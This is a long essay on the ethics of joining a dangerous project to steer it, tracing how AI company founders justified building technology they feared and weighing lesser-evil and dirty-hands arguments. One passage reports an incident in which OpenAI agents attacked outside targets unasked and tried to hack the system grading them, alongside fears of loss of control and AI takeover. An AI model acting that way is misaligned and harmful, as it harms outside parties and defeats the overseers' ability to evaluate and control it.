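# Dirty hands and the lesser evil: joining a dangerous project in order to steer it

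## What does it mean to join a dangerous project in order to steer it?

Steering from inside means taking part in a project in order to make it less harmful than it would otherwise be. People have defended jobs in bad governments, arms programmes and polluting industries on these grounds, and some people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now defend their work the same way.

Suppose a company offers a senior post to a researcher who thinks the technology it is building could kill a great many people. She believes that if she refuses, the company will hire someone less careful and the technology will arrive at about the same time. So she accepts, intending to spend her time there making the technology safer.

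The dangerous project need not involve AI. In Philosophy Talk's *Harmful Jobs, Net Impact*, a law graduate has an offer from the US Environmental Protection Agency under Scott Pruitt. She expects his plans to roll back regulation to do more harm than good, and wonders whether she could soften them from within. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced a similar choice in AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he explained why he was leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He took the job even though he thought such technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying the entire future of the human species.

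### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The technology could do catastrophic harm.
2. It will be built soon whatever we do.
3. We would build it less dangerously, or make others do so.
4. Our joining adds less danger than it removes.
5. No cleaner course, such as campaigning or outside research, would do as well.
6. Reducing harm in this way is permissible.

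So we may join the project. Someone who thinks people must always do whatever has the best results will conclude that we *ought* to join, but most defenders need only the weaker claim that joining is permissible.

Support for premise 1 has to come from technical research, from incidents with existing systems and, where those are lacking, from expert judgement. People fear different kinds of catastrophe. Loss of human control means AI systems pursue their own ends and nobody can correct or stop them. Benton (2026) fears this kind in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He thinks that within a couple of years people may share the world with agents smarter than any human, whose drives diverge from their overseers' and whose capabilities nobody can effectively constrain. Mass misuse means people use AI to do damage on a scale they couldn't before, for instance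 by making a biological weapon. Concentration of power means a company, a government or a group of plotters uses AI to gain control over everyone else that nobody can contest.

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. The California Assembly's analysis of a 2025 transparency bill similarly describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk arising from what a frontier developer does.

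Many people inside these companies accept premise 1. Benton reports that Evan Hubinger, his former manager at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent. When another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 over the risk of extinction, staff who remained there publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people close to the work, though nobody has a track record at forecasting extinction. Anyone who thinks the danger is remote doesn't need the argument to justify working at an AI company.

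The case for joining depends on which catastrophe the researcher fears. A careful company can keep its own models under control and still do nothing about a rival's. If she worries most about concentration of power, a careful company that wins the race could itself be the problem.

Much of the argument depends on premise 2, which rests on forecasts about rivals and governments. Carlsmith does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) currently justify the risk of building it. The only viable kind of justification he sees for trying is that somebody else might do it instead. He admits that this justification has bad versions too, such as wanting to be part of the action.

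But "whatever we do" is a strong phrase, and an odd one from the people doing the building. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the heads of frontier companies were themselves calling for a slowdown in September 2026. Benton is optimistic that the technical means of managing the pace can exist. He thinks political will is missing, as is legal cover for companies that might face antitrust liability if they agreed to slow down together. If he is right, the date of arrival depends partly on decisions that the people citing premise 2 could influence.

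This reasoning is also somewhat circular. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) includes a version of this objection, directed at companies that might mistreat emulated human brains for fear of losing to competitors. If every company reasons this way, together they create the competition that each of them cites. Carlsmith's reply, in the case of the AI race, is that some actors seem set to go ahead regardless of what anyone else does, so one company's restraint would not lead them to hold back. That is a fair answer to a call for one company to shut down alone, but a weaker answer to a call for the leading companies to stop together, at least until someone shows that the holdouts are near enough to the front to matter.

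Premise 2 can also undercut the premises after it. If nothing the researcher does makes any difference, she neither adds danger nor removes it. The argument works only if the technology will arrive more or less regardless of what she does, but its character can still be changed.

Premise 3 concerns that openness, and the relevant evidence is a company's record compared with its rivals': what it tested before release, what it delayed, which promises it kept, and whether others copied it. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes Anthropic's founding premise as a sincere belief that the world would be better off if the people developing very advanced AI understood its risks and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. He left the company in the summer of 2026, no longer confident that the world was better off for its existence. He still credits it with setting precedents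 on safety and transparency, embedding outside evaluators and delaying its next large training run. But he considers the removal of its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions a retreat under competitive pressure. Both defenders and critics of the company can therefore cite his letter. The clause "or make others do so" probably matters more than the rest of the premise, since a careful company among careless ones protects people only from its own models. Anthropic's hope that rivals will copy its practices is known as the "race to the top".

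### Counting what joining changes

Premise 4 depends on what would have happened if the person or company had not taken part. This is hard to establish, as some invented figures show. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent if a certain company never existed. Its safety work, together with that of the rivals who copy it, lowers the chance by three points, but its entry also makes everybody hurry, which raises it by two. The chance is now 19 per cent, so premise 4 holds. But if the rivals would have taken two points' worth of those precautions anyway, the chance without the company would have been 18 per cent, and the company has raised it by a point. The chance is 19 per cent in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at the actual world.

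The two points in that example represent the danger added when a new entrant makes everyone go faster. Insiders disagree about how large that danger really is. When Carlsmith pictures the AI industry with and without Anthropic, he feels worse about the version without it. He thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He sensibly warns that anyone making this comparison should try to imagine what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. Zarkesh thinks the company has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers better models to learn from, and adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google. Both men know the field well, but neither has measured what would have happened without Anthropic, and I would not expect them to.

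A further complication is that more than one competitor can believe premise 3 about itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, calls the result "benevolent preemption". A developer who believes its rival's safety practices are worse than its own will think catastrophe is more likely if the rival builds human-level AI first, so it deploys sooner, out of conscience. If the rival believes the same about the developer, both speed up. At most one of them can be right about who is safer, and hurrying adds danger even if one of them is.

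Premise 5 compares the particular options open to a particular person, so it can be true for one colleague and false for another. Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, because he doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI companies while the public cannot see what goes on inside them. Carlsmith considered a similar objection, that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies developing it. He answered that insiders are well placed to do some of the restraining work, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger, and that somebody has to learn how to make the systems safe in any case. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is more sceptical in general and finds that, in real examples of harmful jobs, there is often a harmless option that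 is almost as good.

Facts alone can't settle premise 6, which needs a moral argument. The usual one is a lesser-evil justification, the claim that a normally forbidden act is permitted because it prevents a much greater harm. Most people who are not strict consequentialists (people who judge acts by their results alone) think that a small surplus of good is not enough. A 2013 post on the blog of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center gives a wartime example in which it does not seem right to bomb a target, foreseeing the deaths of 100 civilians, in order to save 101 others. 80,000 Hours' rough reading of the philosophical literature is that many people want benefits about 100 times the harm, but perhaps only two to five times if the harm is an unintended side effect.

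The hypothetical company fails even the lower test. On the more favorable version of the story, it removed three points of danger and added two, a ratio of 1.5. Perhaps these ratios don't apply here, because they come from cases in which one group is harmed to save another, whereas extinction threatens everybody, including the joiner. A smaller margin might then be enough. Either way, someone can accept every factual premise and still doubt that the margin is large enough to justify joining.

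### Permissible, blameless, and free of further duties

Arguments about people like the researcher often conflate three questions: whether it was permissible for her to join, whether she is to blame if it wasn't, and whether she owes anybody anything afterwards.

The first two differ as a justification differs from an excuse. J. L. Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, illustrates the distinction with a dropped tea-tray. Someone who says "yes, but an emotional storm was about to break out" is claiming that dropping it was a good idea in the circumstances. Someone who says "yes, but there was a wasp" admits that dropping it was bad but asks not to be fully blamed. Berman (2003), in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, describes a near-consensus among legal theorists that justified conduct is not morally wrong, while excused conduct is wrong but the person is not morally to blame.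 Berman thinks this is the wrong account of the criminal law. Bruno, in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, doubts the moral version too, arguing that the standard excuses of ignorance, duress and compulsion can affect whether an act was permissible in the first place. Even if some cases are hard to classify, claiming that an act was right is still different from asking not to be blamed for it.

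A researcher who joins a dangerous project to steer it can offer a justification or an excuse. "I lowered the danger" is a justification, while "I had good reason to think my replacement would be reckless, and I was wrong about him" is an excuse. The plea that someone else would have done it anyway is harder to classify. On its own it is only a claim about what would have happened without the researcher, and it needs other premises before it can justify or excuse joining.

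Someone who joins a dangerous project can also be blameworthy for a choice that turns out well. If she never checked whether her rivals were as bad as she supposed, and took the post mainly for the salary, she may have made the permissible choice by luck. 80,000 Hours advises people to be especially cautious when considering a harmful job that would bring them influence, money or status, and a senior post at a frontier developer can bring all three.

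The question about duties stays open even if she has a complete justification. Philosophers use "dirty hands" for the situation of someone who does what is right or best overall and yet commits a real wrong by doing it. Michael Walzer, who was writing about political leaders, did the most to popularise the term. Such a person seems to justify the act and admit fault at the same time. Philosophers have long disputed whether that makes sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* sets out the difficulty. If it does make sense, the person is left with a moral remainder, such as guilt, regret, or a duty to explain, apologise or repair.

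Most people who join a company are not mainly responsible for what it does, so "complicity" is often a more exact term for their position than "dirty hands". It means responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that is mainly someone else's. The encyclopedia describes a related idea from Jennifer Rubenstein, who studied aid agencies in refugee camps where armed factions exploited the food and medicine. The agencies had to choose between abandoning people in need and staying, which helped to prolong the violence. Rubenstein says agencies in such cases have "spattered hands", because other people do the wrong and the agencies don't intend any harm. A researcher who only studies how to make models safe seems to be in a similar position to the aid worker. That comparison is harder to make for a researcher who trains the next, more powerful model, because she is making the dangerous thing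 herself.

Carlsmith seems to think that people who join a dangerous project still have duties afterward. He wrote his essay partly so that readers could tell how much endorsement his choice implied. In it, he said that everyone who works at Anthropic should face the serious chance that the company plays an important part in human extinction. He also hoped that if he came to think the job was a mistake, he would simply admit it and leave.

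### Founders, employees and funders

The six premises say "we", and it makes a difference who that is.

A founder creates a new competitor. The replaceability argument, that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the same thing, is weakest for her, since the company might not exist without her. She is responsible for all the harm from the acceleration it causes. She also has more influence than anyone else over whether premise 2 stays true, because she can approach rivals and governments to try to change it.

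An employee takes a post that already exists, so she can treat the race as a given more honestly than the head of a company can, and she may not need premise 4 to hold for the company as a whole. Carlsmith says that whether Anthropic does more good than harm is not decisive for him, provided that his own work there does good, and he knows safety researchers at institutions he thinks much worse whose choice he believes is right. He grants that an employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. An old objection to relying on replaceability applies here as well. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog criticises the philosopher William MacAskill's use of the idea in career advice. It cites a Wall Street veteran's estimate that everyone in the mortgage securitisation business would have to give away more than they had ever made to undo the harm they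 had caused. Each of those people could have said, perhaps truly, that someone else would have taken the job, but they still did the harm.

Investors and donors pay for the whole enterprise, so they usually can't defend their involvement, as an employee might, by saying that their own part of the work does good. They lose much of their influence once they have handed over the money, which makes the terms agreed beforehand unusually important. Carlsmith mentions some evidence that early investors in Anthropic got the impression that it had committed not to push the frontier, which would conflict with what it does now. He has not established that the company made this commitment, but an investor who put money in on that understanding was relying on a version of premise 4 that no longer describes the company.

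One person can have more than one of these roles. An early employee with a large shareholding is partly a funder, and if she helped set the company's direction, she is close to being a founder. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic and seeing its shares lose value, though he recognised that some risk of distorted judgement would remain.

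## How have AI developers argued for building what they fear?

Most founders of the leading AI companies have given some version of the argument for steering from inside, usually with a particular rival in mind whom they did not trust to build AI. They seldom defended all six of its premises. Several skipped the fourth, that joining adds less danger than it removes, and almost none discussed the sixth, that reducing harm in this way is permissible.

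### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoping to build general AI, a system that could learn to do most of what people can do. Legg feared it from the start. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board to oversee the technology. They accepted premise 1, about catastrophic harm, and hoped that oversight would make premise 3 true, that they would build it less dangerously than others. But few other companies were trying to build general AI in 2010, so the founders could not easily argue that it would arrive soon whatever they did. Hassabis mostly talked about what it could do for science. The founders were pursuing a benefit and trying to be careful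 about it, rather than choosing a lesser evil.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed his future OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and wrote that in that case it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation drawn largely from the court case between the two men.

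Altman asserted premise 2 in that email and took a step towards premise 3, but he argued for neither. He did not explain why Google would build AI badly, or ask whether a second well-funded laboratory would make Google hurry. Perhaps he didn't need to, since he was writing to Musk, who already shared the worry. A PC Gamer writer who read through the trial documents describes Musk's fears as largely about which company or person might end up controlling general AI. Somebody who fears a single owner has a reason to want a competitor, even one that is no more careful.

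But Altman wanted to do more than compete with Google. On 24 June he told Musk that the mission would be to create the *first* general AI and use it "for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". If OpenAI succeeded, it would hold the position the two men feared Google would hold, so its governance mattered a great deal. In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI has published, Altman proposed that he, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever sit on the board of a non-profit and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and employment contracts would refer to the rule.

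This was at least a concrete mechanism for premise 3, but it covered only releasing a dangerous system, not building one. It also relied on a board that could overrule management. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was not about a release, but it is hard to believe that the same board could have blocked a valuable product for long.

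### Each newcomer safer than the last

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with them in 2021. Futurism attributes their departure to OpenAI's taking billions of dollars from Microsoft and closing off its technology. Amodei has denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason. By his account, the group had its own view of how to build AI safely and wanted to pursue it rather than keep arguing with someone else's. On either account, they had decided that OpenAI would not be the careful developer its founders had promised.

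Musk reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and in July he launched his own laboratory, xAI. He said that an AI built to be curious and seek the truth would want to preserve humanity because people are interesting. The following year he sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding agreement. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers called him a jilted backer who wanted to use someone else's work to help xAI catch up, as opposing lawyers could be expected to say. Still, to justify starting a laboratory four months after asking for a pause, Musk has to rely heavily on premise 2, and his theory about curiosity is weak support for premise 3.

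In June 2024, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Its founders said it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that selling nothing else would protect it from commercial pressure. They also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They did not explain how an outsider could tell whether safety was ahead, or how rivals would respond to another laboratory going as fast as it could.

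Each group thought it had found what was wrong with the company before it, whether that was the owner, the leadership, the secrecy or the need for revenue. Musk, Amodei and Sutskever all knew OpenAI from the inside, so their departures are evidence against OpenAI's version of premise 3. They are much weaker evidence that the new company will do better, because OpenAI's founders sounded just as sincere in 2015. A later section considers whether this repetition also points to a bias in how people judge their own organisations. Each founding also made premise 2 a little truer for the next founder, who could point to one more company that would carry on regardless.

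### Anthropic's case in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is much more thorough than the OpenAI emails. The company said nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It feared that AI might strategically pursue dangerous goals or make innocent mistakes when the stakes were high, and that competition might lead companies or nations to deploy systems they could not trust. These claims support premise 1.

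Anthropic relied on trends to support premise 2. The computing power behind the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and research on "scaling laws" had found that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The company thought these facts supported a greater than 10 per cent likelihood of broadly human-level AI within ten years. But members of the founding team had worked out scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that showed what scale could do, so they were forecasting a trend they had helped to start. They would have liked the transition to take centuries, but wrote that they had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". That sentence treats the pace of AI largely as something people can't control. The trends show that rapid progress was technically possible, but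 Anthropic said little about whether people could choose to go more slowly.

Its argument for premise 5, that no cleaner course would do as well, is the best part of the case. Anthropic gave several reasons why safety researchers need the most capable models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow written principles partly by using feedback from AI.
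- Researchers need to see how the methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with large models can produce compelling evidence of it.

Anthropic added that access to another company's model through its public interface would not be enough, because research on a model's inner workings and training requires building it in-house. Academics without such models could reasonably have agreed with much of this in 2023. The argument is a reply to the view that a worried researcher should work outside the companies, but it is less relevant to the view that she should campaign against building the systems.

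Anthropic recognized the problem with premise 4, warning that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technologies. To limit that danger, it generally did not publish its capabilities research. It also used the first version of Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research and deployed Claude only after the gap with the public state of the art had narrowed. These were real restraints, but the company did not estimate how much they reduced the danger, and it also warned that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind the frontier.

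*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving staff, like the early investors whom Carlsmith mentioned, the impression that the company would show such restraint, and of leading people to expect only "second-best" models. The company then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. *Core views* contains no promise to stay behind, so the accusation has to rest on what the leaders said elsewhere.

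Anthropic committed to a course of action if safety proved unattainable. It described a "pessimistic" scenario in which nobody can control systems much more capable than people, and wrote that in such a world "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Its job would then be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. It would assume that this scenario might be true unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Anthropic's argument therefore has a stopping point, unlike the OpenAI emails, although Anthropic itself would judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

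Matuschak, in the reading notes *Anthropic*, found the essay unpersuasive. Matuschak objected, among other things, that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom would have strong reasons to accelerate, and had not explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its published safety work. The second objection concerns the clause "or make others do so" in premise 3, and Anthropic's answer is the race to the top.

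### The calculated bet and the race to the top

Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than "to cede that ground" to developers who care less about safety. A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, quoted the passage in December 2025.

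One sentence contains premises 1 to 3, though premise 2 appears as an "if" and Anthropic takes for granted that it is one of the safety-focused laboratories. Premise 4 is missing. The phrase about ceding ground hides this gap by implying that the frontier has a fixed number of places, so that a careless company would take any place Anthropic left empty. A new entrant may instead add a competitor without displacing any of the careless ones. The commenter had a cruder objection, asking what was safe about helping the US Department of Defense and the data company Palantir to kill people. The commenter also expected the rich and powerful to monopolise the technology, and preventing runaway AI does little to reassure someone who mainly fears the people in charge of it.

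Amodei (2026) gave the fullest statement of the race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He recalls wondering, before he founded the company, whether he should work in the field at all. He concluded that the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people building AI and the societies governing it, so a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's models. He describes three ways it could do so. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices. Its detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

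Amodei's example of the second mechanism comes from hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is a plausible account of how a company could change its rivals without anybody's agreement, and it answers Matuschak's question directly. But it only works for practices that candidates and customers can see and care about. An expensive precaution deep inside a training process might never come up in a job interview.

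Amodei denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also says outright that a company run in this way could make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist, which *Core views* presented only as a hope. This is the strongest form of premise 4, applied to the company as a whole. The main difficulty, which he admits, is that a company in the lead can pull others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but that its record supports the strategy. He gives no figures for the benefits or the harms, and later sections weigh the evidence.

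### Dropping the promise to pause alone

Anthropic had said in *Core views* that it planned to promise publicly not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. It made that promise in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it fell short. This was a promise to pause unilaterally, whatever rivals did. It was among the best evidence the company could offer anyone who doubted premise 3.

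On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research, which "could result in a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*, in a remark quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

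In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) explained why its old policy had become hard to run. The company had expected its thresholds to produce clear moments of alarm that would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining the higher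 levels loosely enough to make compliance easy would have undermined the spirit of the policy, so it chose to rewrite the policy openly.

That candour deserves credit, but the central argument has gaps. Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of a situation it feared but conceded had not yet arisen, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones race on. It also counted only what the world would lose if it paused. If being ahead accelerates the field, as Amodei wrote nine months later, then dropping back should slow the field somewhat. The loss may still outweigh this gain, but Anthropic did not show that it would.

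The replacement is a set of conditional commitments. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those able to replace its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until it matches their precautions.

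Neither commitment covers the case in which a careless rival is close behind, which is when people most often make the lesser-evil argument. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances as well, a point it first added in April, but this wording does not bind it to anything. Premise 2 has in effect weakened the support for premise 3. Because others will race anyway, the careful company no longer promises the restraint that set it apart as careful.

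Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, made a related criticism at the time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments and would instead release models whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He appreciated the honesty, and thought it better to break a commitment officially than to break it silently later. Futurism suggested more harshly that Anthropic might be going the way of the rivals its founders had left. According to Semafor, one of Anthropic's board members defended the change as a refusal to tie the company to the mast. But Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, and a company that expects commercial pressure might want binding commitments for the same reason.

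Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without action from regulators. By 2026, DeepMind's leader was using this premise, which its founders could hardly have used in 2010.

### Slowing down without falling behind

Amodei's view of premise 2 changed during the year. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that if companies in democratic countries agreed to slow down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He allowed that development could slow slightly if controls on chip exports held those countries back. In June he called for binding regulation modelled on the US agency that certifies aircraft. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace"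 at which they improve their models.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He added that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

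Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but their presence does not by itself slow development. Any slowing would come from the other two steps, which need rivals or governments to take part, so the essay fits the February policy closely. Amodei hoped that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", since everyone would slow together and keep their place.

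In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei, who proposed the slowdown, was winning the race and preparing to take his company public. The suspicion is reasonable, because a leader does gain when everyone slows at once. But people will probably listen to a call to slow down from someone with a lead to lose when they would ignore one from a professor. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. His deeper complaint, that the industry should not police itself, applies less well to Amodei, who wanted governments to make the first step of his proposal compulsory for other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) doubted that the measures would address the danger Amodei described.

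Amodei thinks slowing makes sense now but would have been pointless in 2023, when studying weak models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, the best argument in *Core views*, that safety researchers need ever more capable systems to study, has lost much of its force for now, because they already have plenty to study. The remaining arguments are for gaining influence over rivals and keeping ahead of China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

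In November Amodei set out principles for shared limits, while repeating that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is in tension with the February reasoning, since rivals would presumably carry on in that case too. The two are compatible if a leading company's decision to stop would be strong enough evidence to move governments, as Anthropic hoped in 2023 when it wrote of sounding the alarm. If so, however, a lone pause could do some good.

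On the last day of the month, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So one company could at least afford a short delay, though six weeks is probably too short to show whether careless rivals would take the lead.

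The next day, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the plan did not go far enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise is a much stronger objection to a company stopping alone with no plan for starting again than to a pause of this kind, which ends if the others refuse to slow down.

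## Can an act be right and still leave the person guilty?

A founder could be right about all six premises and still have done something to feel guilty about. In *Political Action* (1973), Walzer argued that this often happens to politicians and called it the problem of dirty hands.

Michael Walzer argues that an act of government can be "exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms", meaning that it does the most good overall, and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong. He was joining a debate about the rules of war, in which Thomas Nagel had suggested that somebody might have to choose between breaking an important moral principle and allowing a disaster, and do wrong either way. The philosophers Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare denied that anyone could be in this position. Walzer sided with Nagel and applied the idea to politics, where he thinks nobody can govern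 innocently. He took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which the communist leader Hoerderer asks a young idealist whether he thinks anybody can.

### The candidate and the captured rebel

Walzer imagines a candidate in an election that he ought to win. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who can deliver votes, giving him school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate hates the idea. Some people support him because they believe he would never make such a deal. He suspects that he wants the office more than the good he could do with it, and worries that making deals like this now may leave him unable to achieve what made the campaign worthwhile. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, he should make the deal, and that his supporters should want *him* to make it because he has these scruples.

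In the other example, a politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war that he has always opposed. He travels to the colony's capital to negotiate with the rebels. There he learns that bombs hidden in apartment buildings will go off within 24 hours, and that a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. He believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he orders the man tortured.

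Walzer thinks the leader in this example has committed a moral crime, so it is not enough for him to feel very bad. St Augustine described a soldier who was melancholy about killing in a just war, but Augustine did not think the soldier had done wrong. For Walzer, the leader's willingness to admit and bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is good enough for politics and not too good for it.

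Eggert (2023) recalls in *Dirty Hands Defended* that in 2002 the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, Wolfgang Daschner, ordered his officers to threaten a kidnapper with torture because he feared that an 11-year-old boy was about to die. His fear was reasonable, but the kidnapper had already killed the boy, so the threat could not have saved him. Walzer recognises this problem, and says that politicians commit crimes that they only *think* they ought to commit. Likewise, anybody who joins a dangerous project because of a forecast about what others will do only thinks that they ought to join.

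### The case that there is no paradox

If "right" means that the leader ought to give the order, all things considered, and "wrong" means that he ought not to, Walzer seems to have contradicted himself. Brandt thought that a person who followed the proper guidelines and made the proper calculations would always find that one course was right, or that it didn't matter which he took. Hare thought people believe otherwise because they learn simple principles as children, such as never torturing anyone, and these sometimes conflict with what they conclude when they think more carefully. In his view, the careful conclusion settles the matter, and the sense of being trapped is left over from their upbringing.

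In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, Nielsen (2007) examined whether politicians who take horrible measures to avoid worse evils are guilty of moral crimes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that somebody faced with two evils should always choose the lesser, and that the person will probably feel guilty, but feeling guilty is different from being guilty. This position fits many ordinary cases. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take an injured stranger to hospital may feel awful about it, yet hardly anyone would say he had done wrong.

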